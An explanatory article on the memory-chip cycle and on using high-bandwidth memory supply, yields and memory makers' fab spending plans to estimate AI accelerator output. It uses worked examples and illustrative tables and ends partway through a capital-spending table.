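# Memory-chip investment and high-bandwidth memory as signals of the AI hardware cycle

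## Memory chips and the cycle behind the signal

Memory chips hold the data that a computer's processors work on. Most are commodities, and for about fifty years the market has swung between shortage and surplus. The main driver of demand is now the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), whose processors need a special form of memory. Three companies supply almost all of it. Analysts therefore study these companies' factory spending, prices and commitments to customers to try to judge how fast AI computing is growing and when the boom will end.

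### DRAM, NAND flash and high-bandwidth memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers, servers and phones. Each cell stores one bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip must read and rewrite its cells many times a second, and it loses all its data when the power goes off. NAND flash, which is used in solid-state drives, is slower and cheaper than DRAM and keeps data without power.

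High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight or twelve DRAM dies, each a separate piece of silicon cut from a wafer, with wires running vertically through them. The stack sits beside the processor in the same package. In *The Memory Wall*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) count more than 1,200 signal wires through a stack. A stack moves 1,024 bits at a time, or 2,048 in the HBM4 generation, compared with 16 for one of the low-power DRAM chips used in phones.

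That width matters because an AI accelerator repeatedly reads the numbers that make up an AI model from memory, and idles when they arrive too slowly. An accelerator is a processor built for AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Of the cheaper alternatives to HBM, graphics memory runs into capacity limits, and low-power DRAM serves at best as a slower second tier. Accelerator makers therefore pay more for HBM, which in 2024 cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard server DRAM, by the estimate of Patel and colleagues. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts it at half the production cost of an AI chip. Customers can't add the memory later because packaging joins the processor and memory stacks into a single part, so a processor without its HBM is unfinished stock.

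Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. They also make more than 90 per cent of all DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CXMT of China ranks fourth in DRAM. More companies sell NAND, including Kioxia, Sandisk and China's YMTC.

### From shortage to surplus

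A memory cycle usually starts with a new kind of machine. In *Memory Mania*, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) list the PC, the smartphone, cloud computing and now the AI accelerator, each of which increased both the number of machines and the memory in each one. In *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket*, Roytburg (2026) reports that an AI server needs roughly eight to ten times the DRAM of an ordinary server.

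Memory makers cannot suddenly increase bit supply, the total memory capacity the industry produces, and the ways they can raise it differ greatly in speed. Node migration means moving an existing line to a finer process, which gets more bits from each wafer. Samsung's newest process yields about 70 per cent more bits per wafer than the one it used two generations earlier, but a new process produces many faulty chips at first. Aasholm (2024) estimates in *Oops, we did it again! Memory Companies Investment Strategy* that adding machines to a fab (a chip factory) takes two or three quarters, and that a new fab takes two to three years to build and fill. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* gives three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output. The longer figure includes testing the process and the slow climb to full production, which probably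 explains most of the difference. Each new fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS.

With supply fixed, prices adjust sharply to demand. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter to 28 May 2026, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, while its cost of goods sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Nearly all of the increase in revenue came from higher prices. Buyers who fear going without may also double order, placing more orders than they need in order to secure a share. Chipmakers then have trouble telling how much of the demand is real.

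Profits like these pay for new fabs, and every maker earns them at the same time. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Roytburg that companies have always raced to add capacity when prices were high, and that prices crashed when the capacity arrived all at once. He recalled that about three years earlier, when the industry was losing money, he spoke with an executive who was waiting for the right point in the cycle to break ground on a fab. Shih said the right time to start would have been then, in the middle of the slump. Aasholm similarly says that a maker needs to invest most when it has the least money, though few do.

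An example with invented numbers shows how much of this comes from the delay alone. Suppose demand, measured at the old price, jumps from 100 units to 130 and then grows by 10 units a year. Each year the makers together order new capacity equal to that year's shortage, which starts producing two years later. They order nothing in a surplus.

| Year (invented figures) | Demand | Supply | Balance | New capacity ordered |
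|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 | −30 | 30 |
| 2 | 140 | 100 | −40 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | −20 | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 | +10 | 0 |
| 5 | 170 | 190 | +20 | 0 |
| 6 | 180 | 190 | +10 | 0 |
| 7 | 190 | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 200 | 190 | −10 | 10 |

A surplus appears in this table even though demand never falls. The makers cause it in year 2, when they order 40 units to close a gap that the 30 units already under construction will partly fill. If they had subtracted those 30, they would have ordered 10, and the market would have stayed 20 units short from year 3 on. A maker that held back alone would lose those sales to a rival. Real makers know roughly what their rivals are building, and real customers buy less as prices rise, so the example overstates how blindly makers order. But the last row, in which nobody orders during the surplus and another shortage follows,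 is realistic enough.

Makers mostly keep their fabs running once the surplus arrives, because most of the cost is sunk. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a wafer costs $1,000 to make, with $600 going to the building and machines and $400 to materials, power and labour. If the wafer's chips now sell for $700, the maker loses $300 on each wafer it makes. If it stops, it loses $600 per wafer, because it still bears the cost of the building and machines. Stopping reduces its losses only when the price drops below $400. Makers do cut back in the worst slumps. Patel and colleagues estimate that fab use ranges from about 95 per cent in a strong boom to as low as 50 per cent in a deep downturn. They also point out that node migration continues when demand weakens, so bit supply can keep growing well into a slump.

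As a result, prices fall towards cost and sometimes below it. In its quarterly report to US regulators for the period ending 26 February, Micron (2026) acknowledged that it had at times sold below its manufacturing cost. Over the previous five fiscal years, the yearly change in its average DRAM price ranged from a rise of just over 40 per cent to a fall of nearly 50 per cent.

### Whether AI has changed the pattern

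Some analysts think the memory cycle no longer works as it did. High prices ordinarily drive customers away, but TechInsights argues that AI buyers mostly stay because less memory means less AI and they have no substitute. *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market*, also from TechInsights, holds that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. Both points have some merit. A customer designs an accelerator around a particular HBM generation and cannot shop around for it as a PC maker can for DRAM.

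But neither point changes how long it takes to build new capacity. Buyers who ignore price prolong a shortage and push prices higher, which gives makers more money and reason to build. If those buyers ever have enough, lower prices will not lead them to buy much more, and prices could fall correspondingly steeply. HBM is also less separate from ordinary DRAM than it looks, because it starts on the same wafers and uses more of them for the same number of bits. Micron warns in its risk disclosures that if HBM demand weakens and makers move that capacity back, the supply of ordinary DRAM could rise significantly. Disappointing AI demand would then lower laptop memory prices even if no one opened a new fab. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, also expects the cycle to continue despite AI, according to Kiplinger's *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*.

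### What high capital spending can mean

Economists call an indicator leading if it turns before the thing it tracks, coincident if it turns at the same time, and lagging if it turns afterward. The most important turn here is a phase change between shortage and surplus. *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (Hutcheson, 2025) describes the DRAM shortage of late 2025 as in some ways a classic reversal of the 2023 chip glut.

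Whether a measure is a leading or coincident indicator depends on what it is used to track. In the invented table, orders for new capacity peak in year 2, when the shortage is worst, so they are a coincident indicator of unmet demand. They are also a leading indicator of the surplus, which begins two years after that peak.

The same holds for capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment. High capital spending by memory makers can mean that customers have committed to buy, but it can also mean a surplus two or three years later. In its June 2026 results, Micron announced record investment and multi-year agreements with customers, and presented the two together as proof of durable demand. Investors had been less enthusiastic about similar news three months earlier. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that the company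 would spend more than $25 billion in its fiscal year, compared with the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and that the figure detracted from an otherwise upbeat forecast.

By July the doubts had spread. Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory stocks had stalled as investors wondered whether the AI spending boom would end in oversupply. In October, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that the two chipmakers expected shortages to last for years despite their rising investment. They know their own building schedules better than anyone, but they also have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because buyers who expect one will commit to buying more memory.

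These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* forecasts no relief before 2028, and Wang's July headline places a possible glut in that same year. Roytburg dates volume production at the makers' new fabs to late 2027 or 2028. The makers could therefore have too many fabs in 2028 even if demand in 2026 is entirely real. A record budget is decent evidence that AI companies want memory now, but it doesn't show whether they will want all that the new fabs can produce once they start up.

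Whether a memory maker's capital spending looks high depends on whether it is measured in dollars or relative to revenue. Micron's spending on property, plant and equipment rose from $2.9 billion in the quarter to May 2025 to $7.8 billion a year later. But its revenue grew faster, so its capital intensity (capital spending divided by revenue over the same period) fell from about 32 per cent to 19 per cent.

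### Who watches, and for what

Investors mainly care about when the memory cycle turns. Kerwin frames their question as when the cycle will peak and how far it will then fall. Share prices tend to move before profits do, so investors who wait for weak earnings usually act too late.

Companies that buy hardware have to decide whether to sign supply contracts now or wait. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google can afford the prices and worry more about getting enough. Makers of phones and laptops have thinner margins. DRAM can account for up to 30 per cent of their input costs, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, and Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 per cent going into 2026. A long-term agreement, a supply contract running several years, protects such a firm if the shortage lasts but hurts it if prices collapse the year after.

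Governments are involved in the memory market in several ways. In June 2026 a group of US trade associations, representing carmakers, medical-device firms and retailers among others, asked the Trump administration to address the memory shortage. The US government is also helping to fund the expansion, with more than $6 billion for Micron's new fabs, so it has a stake in whether they open during a surplus. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, counts future overcapacity among the policy risks. HBM is also a strategic good. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024 because a shortage of HBM leads to a shortage of AI accelerators.

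That link interests people who forecast AI computing. SemiAnalysis, for instance, models memory production fab by fab and compares it with demand for each type of memory. These forecasters care more about quantities than profits, so a fall in memory prices that is bad for investors can still point to more AI computing. If prices drop because new fabs have opened, more accelerators can ship, but fewer will if prices drop because cloud companies have stopped ordering.

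## Working out AI chip output from high-bandwidth memory supply

Since no AI accelerator can ship without its HBM, the supply of good HBM dies caps the number that reach the market. Five numbers are enough to calculate the cap:

accelerators = (wafers × dies per wafer × combined yield) ÷ (stacks per accelerator × dies per stack)

Dividing the total number of DRAM dies that end up in finished accelerators by the number in each accelerator gives the number of accelerators. The number in each one is easy to find because chip designers advertise how much memory their products have. The total depends on wafer output and on combined yield, which is the share of dies that survive testing, stacking and packaging. Memory makers reveal little about wafers or yields, so outsiders have to estimate the total.

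### Filling in the formula

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, which entered mass production in 2026, has 288 GB of HBM4, according to Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. The HBM4 stack that SK Hynix developed for Rubin has twelve dies of 24 gigabits each, according to heise online's *Stack memory with 36 GByte per chip*. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, each stack holds 36 GB, so Rubin must have eight stacks, or 96 dies.

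Die size determines how many dies fit on a wafer. *Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for an HBM stack. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 500 dies of that size, after allowing for a 3-millimetre margin and the incomplete dies around the edge. The estimate is rough because a stack's footprint may not exactly match the size of its dies, and newer generations tend to have larger dies.

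Yield is the least certain term. Some of the loss happens in stacking, where one bad bond can ruin every die in the stack. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives a simple model in which each layer bonds successfully 99 per cent of the time. An eight-layer stack then survives 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸) and a twelve-layer stack 89 per cent (0.99¹², though the paper gives 87). Real stacks do worse, since small misalignments add up. A few more stacks are lost when they are packaged with the processor. Epoch AI puts the yield of that step at 95 to 99 per cent for the established process and a little lower for the newer one that Nvidia adopted with Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

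No maker publishes the share of dies that pass testing before stacking. SK Hynix raised its target for HBM4 yield after beating the old one, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, but the company gave no figure. If 70 per cent pass, multiplying by 89 per cent for stacking and 96 per cent for packaging gives a combined yield of about 60 per cent. Of the 50 million dies on 100,000 wafers, 30 million would then reach finished products, enough for 312,500 Rubins. The total would be about 260,000 at a combined yield of 50 per cent and about 365,000 at 70 per cent.

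Analysts who have an estimate of HBM output in bits can divide it by the memory in each accelerator, without the uncertain terms. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, calculate that 27,690 million gigabits would be nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand in 2026 and about 7 per cent of demand for all DRAM. This implies HBM demand of about 34,600 million gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes. That is enough for 15 million accelerators with 288 GB each, and for more in practice because many accelerators have less memory. This is an estimate of demand, but it equals about 9 per cent of all DRAM bits, the same share of supply that the market-research firm TrendForce expects HBM to reach at the end of 2026. At a combined yield of 60 per cent, the makers would have to process about 400,000 wafers a month to produce that much HBM.

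### Twelve layers or eight

Designers can also get more accelerators from the same supply by putting less memory in each one. The table shows how many eight-stack accelerators 30 million good dies would supply.

| Stack | Dies per accelerator | Memory per stack | Memory per accelerator | Accelerators from 30 million dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 24-gigabit dies | 96 | 36 GB | 288 GB | 312,500 |
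| 8 layers, 24-gigabit dies | 64 | 24 GB | 192 GB | 468,750 |
| 12 layers, 32-gigabit dies | 96 | 48 GB | 384 GB | 312,500 |
| 8 layers, 32-gigabit dies | 64 | 32 GB | 256 GB | 468,750 |

Cutting each stack from twelve layers to eight lets the same number of dies supply 50 per cent more accelerators. The gain rises to about 56 per cent under the simple stacking model because shorter stacks fail less often.

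If the maker also switches to 32-gigabit dies, each die holds a third more data and, unless it is made on a finer process, takes up about a third more wafer area. A wafer would then yield a quarter fewer dies, and replacing 36 GB stacks with 32 GB ones would supply only 12.5 per cent more accelerators. With a finer process, the gain would be between 12.5 and 50 per cent.

Nvidia began to consider such a change in the summer of 2026. It had planned to use twelve-layer HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, in Rubin Ultra, which was due in the second half of 2027. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia was by then also evaluating eight-layer HBM4E and both eight-layer and twelve-layer HBM4. Kwon reported samples with 192 GB and 256 GB, which match the eight-layer rows of the table. Nvidia had originally announced up to 1 TB.

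The change also affected the current generation. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4. By late October, the two makers aimed to start volume shipments of the eight-layer version in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

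Investors worried that the largest buyer of HBM was about to need less of it. SK Hynix responded on its 28 October earnings call, without naming the customer. Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*, reports the company's explanation that customers have to build as many accelerators as they can from a limited supply, and that using shorter stacks gives them more stacks for the same total capacity. Customers' requests came to more than twice what SK Hynix could supply. The company also said that larger dies would make up for much of the lost capacity. According to Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, the company was referring to a change from twelve-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E, which the table shows as a reduction from 36 GB to 32 GB per stack.

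The arithmetic supports SK Hynix's account, but it can't establish the customer's motive, and SK Hynix has an interest in a flattering explanation. Cost is another possible motive. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, linked the move to rising prices, and had earlier mentioned heat, packaging yields and tight supply. TrendForce believes that Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster data transfer and that shipping more GPUs comes second, which doesn't fit well with SK Hynix's account. According to Kwon (2026), in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that all customers were looking at their memory configurations and that AMD could adjust them where more memory did little to lower the total cost of a job. AI buyers may have no substitute for HBM, as TechInsights argues, but they can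 evidently use less of it.

Total bits are a better guide to demand than bits per chip. If stacks are shorter because HBM is scarce, makers will still sell every bit they produce and designers will ship more accelerators. If buyers have found that they need less memory, unsold HBM will pile up or its price will weaken. In August TrendForce forecast that HBM shipments would grow by 50 to 60 per cent in bits in 2027 and still fall short of demand. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia had similarly halved the low-power DRAM on its next processor modules because suppliers had allocated it too little, while planning to ship more modules.

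Forecasts of accelerator numbers depend heavily on how much memory each accelerator is assumed to have. Suppose every accelerator had 288 GB in 2026, and HBM output then grew by 50 to 60 per cent. If the next year's accelerators had 384 GB, which TrendForce expected for Rubin Ultra as late as June, their number could grow by 13 to 20 per cent. If they had 192 GB, it could grow by 125 to 140 per cent.

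More accelerators do not bring a proportional gain in useful work. A shorter memory stack has as many connections to the processor as a taller one, so at the same signal speed it delivers data just as fast. Patel and colleagues find that this data speed usually limits a chip running a language model. But the memory also has to hold the model and the record of each conversation. An accelerator with 192 GB can handle fewer or shorter conversations at once than one with 288 GB, and a large model needs more of the 192 GB accelerators.

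### Wafer area per bit

HBM uses far more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will account for 22 per cent of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but 9 per cent of their DRAM bits. On those figures, HBM will use about 2.9 times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM, or (22/9) ÷ (78/91). The same calculation for the end of 2025 gives 2.5. Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at roughly three, approaching four with HBM4.

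Much of the extra area goes to the vertical wires, which leave less room for memory cells. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary DRAM, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16. HBM therefore needs 1.85 times the area for the same capacity, before any losses. Losing 11 per cent of stacks raises that to about 2.1. For the ratio to reach three, the share of printed dies that are good would also have to be only about 70 per cent as high on HBM wafers as on ordinary ones. That is plausible, since Patel and colleagues think HBM's yield problems are worse on the wafer than in stacking.

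An AI boom therefore causes shortages in products unrelated to AI. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the HBM in one Rubin uses as much wafer as 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. Dong reports that SK Hynix expects PC and phone shipments to fall as memory becomes scarcer and more expensive. Some suppliers have started selling PC memory modules with half the usual number of chips. Ke (2026), in *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*, estimates that these reduce performance by less than 10 per cent in tasks limited by memory latency, but by 40 to 60 per cent in tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

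Weak phone and PC sales can free wafers for AI, but a wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent fall in consumer-device shipments would release about 11 billion gigabits of DRAM. The same wafers would yield only about 3.7 billion gigabits of HBM, enough for 1.6 million Rubins. To convert a line to HBM, makers would also need more of the equipment that forms the vertical wires, which is the main bottleneck.

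Memory makers also may not want to convert DRAM capacity to HBM. They set HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices rose every quarter. TrendForce calculates that by early 2026 a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of DRAM for 64 GB server modules. AI companies now have to outbid other memory buyers for wafers, so the wafer term in the formula depends partly on whether they do.

### How long before installation makers produce the HBM

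Epoch AI assumes that HBM goes into the package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, with a range of 8 to 16 weeks. It therefore matches two-thirds of each quarter's accelerator sales to HBM from the previous quarter and one-third to HBM from the same quarter. The processor's own wafers are ready slightly earlier. Epoch AI estimates that this happens 10 weeks before the sale in its *Methodology*, 12 weeks in its *FAQ* and 16 weeks in a separate analysis of 2025 supply.

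SK Hynix began volume shipments of twelve-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*. On Epoch AI's range, the first accelerators with that memory would have gone on sale between late August and late October. Building them into servers, delivering them and connecting them to power might take another one or two months, though this is an assumption and will vary by site. HBM would then leave the memory maker about three to six months before the accelerator starts work.

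HBM shipments therefore lead installed computing, but only by a quarter or two. They are much less useful for predicting a fall in demand, because customers commit to the memory well before makers deliver it. By October 2026 SK Hynix had already agreed its HBM volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers. If those customers' demand fell in spring 2027, shipments could continue for months.

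Stockpiles make the interval longer and less regular. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200 accelerators in stock, probably for Chinese customers awaiting export approval, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Their HBM counted towards that year's demand, although none of the accelerators was in use yet. A year earlier, Chinese companies had rushed to buy HBM before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December 2024, enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators at four stacks each.

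### HBM as a ceiling on AI computing

Epoch AI tested whether HBM limits accelerator production by estimating how much of the world's supply the four leading US designers used. For each chip made by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, it multiplied the number produced by the memory per chip and the price per gigabyte. It then added an allowance for packaging losses and divided the total by the size of the HBM market. The four companies used 64 to 68 per cent of HBM through 2024, then 92 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 per cent in the fourth.

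Packaging, by contrast, became less of a constraint. The designers depend on CoWoS, a process in which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring. They used 98 to 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025, and about 85 per cent after TSMC expanded it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025 and that memory was the main bottleneck after that.

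The quarterly figures are less certain than those for the full year, when the four companies used about 90 per cent of HBM. The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end stock Epoch AI assigns to the fourth quarter. Export controls also raised the four companies' share by removing Chinese buyers, and would have done so even without a shortage. But SK Hynix and Micron had no HBM left to sell that year, so the conclusion is probably right for late 2025.

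Estimating AI chip output from HBM supply is less secure for 2026 and 2027. The four designers used only 10 to 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers in 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more. They have since begun moving their main products to N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027, which leaves few other customers to outbid. They call N3 capacity one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest, and memory the next. SemiAnalysis is not entirely consistent about this, since its subscriber-only *Accelerator & HBM Model* describes HBM as the binding constraint for most accelerators.

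The limit can also differ between companies. Chiam and colleagues think packaging is becoming easier to get, partly because other firms can do some of the work. But Nvidia has secured about half of projected CoWoS packaging output for 2026, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. Smaller designers have to compete for the rest, so extra HBM might not let them make any more accelerators.

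A shortage of electricity doesn't stop factories from making accelerators, but it can stop customers from switching them on, so HBM shipments could keep rising while new computing capacity stalled. In *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, Creative Strategies expects energy to replace computing hardware as the binding constraint. SK Hynix is more optimistic and cites forecasts that approved power capacity will more than double in 2027.

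Processor supply also limits how many more accelerators can be built by using shorter memory stacks. If the stacks in all 15 million accelerators in the earlier example had eight layers of the same dies instead of twelve, the memory would be enough for 22.5 million accelerators, but designers would need 7.5 million more processors. Chiam and colleagues estimate that diverting a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would produce only about 0.7 million more Rubins.

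## Reading factory spending plans

HBM shipments signal new computing capacity a few months ahead, while memory makers' factory plans signal it two to five years ahead, though the makers can delay or drop many of those plans. One announcement may include both machines that will be running within a year and buildings that will stand empty for several years. To judge the effect on supply, an analyst needs to know which stage each project has reached and what the money will buy.

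### From announcement to output

A new fab goes through seven stages. The delays in the table are approximate because sites differ and stages overlap, but they are consistent with the combined range of two to five years that Aasholm and TechInsights give for a new fab.

| Stage | Usual delay before the next stage | How easily the maker can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | None fixed, and it may lead nowhere | At once, usually at no cost |
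| Land and shell | 1–2 years, longer if permits are slow | Can pause, and loses only the money already spent |
| Clean room (the filtered, vibration-free production floor) | 6–12 months for each part | Can finish one part and leave the rest bare |
| Equipment orders | 6–18 months, mostly while builders are still at work | Can postpone delivery or send machines elsewhere, but may lose deposits |
| Installation | 3–6 months | Rarely stops, since most of the money has gone |
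| Qualification (test wafers and customers' approval) | 3–6 months | Tests can fail or run late, but makers seldom abandon them |
| Volume output | 6–12 months to reach full output | Only by leaving paid-for machines idle |

Micron's fabs in Idaho show how much the total can vary. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from ID1, its first new fab there, in the second half of 2027 and had just begun designing a second, ID2. By December 2026, it expected ID1 to start production in mid-2027 and ID2 in mid-2028, according to *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房* (Li, 2026). On that schedule, ID2 would take less than three years from the start of design, and ID1 nearly five years from its groundbreaking in September 2022. Micron attributes the slow pace of building to construction lead times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers, according to moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

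A fab also reaches full output long after its first wafers, so an analyst who counts its whole capacity from that point will forecast a surplus about a year too early. Government grants can help outsiders date the earlier stages. Micron received one payment under the CHIPS Act, the US subsidy law for chip factories, for reaching a construction milestone at ID1.

Output can rise much faster where a clean room already exists. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (November 2025) linked SK Hynix's higher budget to new HBM4 capacity at M15X, a fab in Cheongju. Dong reports that SK Hynix expected M15X to be full by the end of 2026. With that fab filling up and other lines moving to a finer process, the company forecast that its DRAM shipments would rise by about 25 per cent in the fourth quarter.

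### A shell is an option on capacity

The owner of a shell can add capacity quickly but does not have to. In an invented example, a shell and clean room cost $5 billion and the machines cost $13 billion. In two years, the market is equally likely to be strong or weak. Over its life, the fab would earn $25 billion in a strong market and $8 billion in a weak one, before subtracting the cost of building and equipping it.

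A maker that commits to the whole fab now will spend $18 billion and earn $16.5 billion on average, a loss of $1.5 billion. If it builds only the shell, it can wait and buy the machines only in a strong market. The shell costs $5 billion and gives the maker an even chance of a $12 billion gain, for an average profit of $1 billion. Building a shell can therefore make sense even if the maker thinks a glut is as likely as a shortage.

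Once the machines are installed, the $13 billion is sunk, and the maker will run them to earn the $8 billion even in a weak market. Analysts can therefore treat installed equipment as near-certain supply, except in the deepest slumps.

A maker with an empty shell can respond to the next price rise in about one to two years, rather than two to five, which limits how long a shortage can last. The option to fill the shell later also protects the maker against building too early. But if all three makers hold empty shells, they may still all fill them in response to the same price rise.

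### SK Hynix's Yongin cluster

SK Hynix's largest project is a group of four planned fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul. The company announced the site in February 2019. In July 2024 its board approved an initial 9.4 trillion won for the first fab building, with completion due in May 2027. Construction began in February 2025, six years after the announcement. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) mentions a $500 billion SK Hynix facility, presumably Yongin, that was due to come online in February 2027, about three months ahead of the original schedule.

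The $500 billion is a poor guide to supply, because most of it is for fabs that SK Hynix has yet to equip and may build much later. Only the first fab is likely to affect the market before 2028. Based on the rough delays in the table, a clean room that opens in February 2027 would start delivering chips in volume between August 2027 and February 2028, and reach full output 6 to 12 months after that.

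Asked about the risk of overproduction on its October 2026 earnings call, SK Hynix said it would build the shells at Yongin and at M17, another new fab, earlier than planned, but open their clean rooms in phases and bring in machines as demand required. Kwon reports that the company checks customers' finances, their ability to raise money and the readiness of the rest of their supply chain, as well as their demand forecasts and spending plans. This is almost exactly the option strategy. It is sensible, but it is also what a company would want to tell shareholders who fear a glut.

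SK Hynix may have less freedom than the plan implies. It told investors on the same call that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and that demand under negotiation would take up practically all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. If it has promised customers chips that only new fabs can make, it has to equip at least some of those fabs even if prices fall. Clean-room openings and equipment deliveries will therefore be better signs of supply than further announcements about shells.

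### What the money buys

Memory makers spend capital mainly on adding wafer capacity, node migration, HBM stacking and research. Only the first raises the number of wafers they can process. A plan to add wafers usually mentions a new clean room or a number of wafers per month. A plan for node migration names the process, such as Samsung's 1c or Micron's 1-gamma. Spending on stacking pays for machines that make the vertical wires, bonding equipment and packaging lines. Some new clean rooms don't add wafers. Micron's new one in Singapore is for packaging HBM, and should start production in early 2027 according to CFi.CN's *美光上调资本开支至500亿 洁净室建设加速落地* (2026).

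Chipmakers record much of their research as an operating expense, not as capital spending. Samsung spent 41.8 trillion won on research in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 56.9 trillion on plant and equipment across the whole company (Park, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). Capital spending does include pilot lines and test equipment, which add hardly any supply.

Moving an existing line to a finer process can add as many bits as building a new fab. Samsung's 1c process reportedly yields about 70 per cent more bits per wafer than its 1a process. If Samsung converted a 1a line that starts 100,000 wafers a month and kept the same number of starts, it would gain as many bits as from a new 1a fab starting 70,000 a month. However, a finer process takes more steps, so the same floor space usually handles fewer wafers. The gain in bits also depends on the product, since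 HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM.

| What the line makes | Wafers (1a line = 100) | Bits (1a line = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM on 1a | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary DRAM on 1c | 100 | 170 |
| Ordinary DRAM on 1c, if it loses 15 per cent of its wafers | 85 | 145 |
| HBM on 1c | 100 | 57 |

The same conversion can thus raise bit supply by 70 per cent or cut it by 43 per cent. Samsung makes its HBM4 on 1c, so it is hard to judge how its line conversions will affect bit supply without knowing which chips the lines will make. TechInsights' *A Massive Reallocation of Memory Capex* (2025) forecasts that HBM will take most of the makers' spending in the second half of the decade.

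This supports SK Hynix's argument that supply does not grow in proportion to investment and the number of fabs. Micron makes a similar case. Li reports that the company expects the industry's bit supply to grow by a little over 20 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, because newer generations of HBM use more wafer area and newer low-power DRAM has larger dies. Both companies gain if investors believe them, but the arithmetic is sound as long as the wafers go to HBM. If chipmakers later moved those wafers back to ordinary DRAM, the same fabs would produce far more bits.

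### The spending series for 2025 to 2027

TrendForce estimated in November 2025 that DRAM makers' capital spending would rise by 14 per cent, from $53.7 billion in 2025 to $61.3 billion in 2026. The first two columns below show its estimates for each maker, where the 2025 figures are calculated from its growth rates. The other columns show the companies' own figures, which cover all their products.

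| | DRAM only, 2025 (TrendForce) | DRAM only, 2026 (TrendForce) | All spending, 2025 | All spending, 2026 | All spending, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $18.0bn | $20.0bn | 52.7tn won | 84.4tn won | – |
| SK Hynix | $17.5bn | $20.5bn | – | – | "Considerably larger" than in 2026 |
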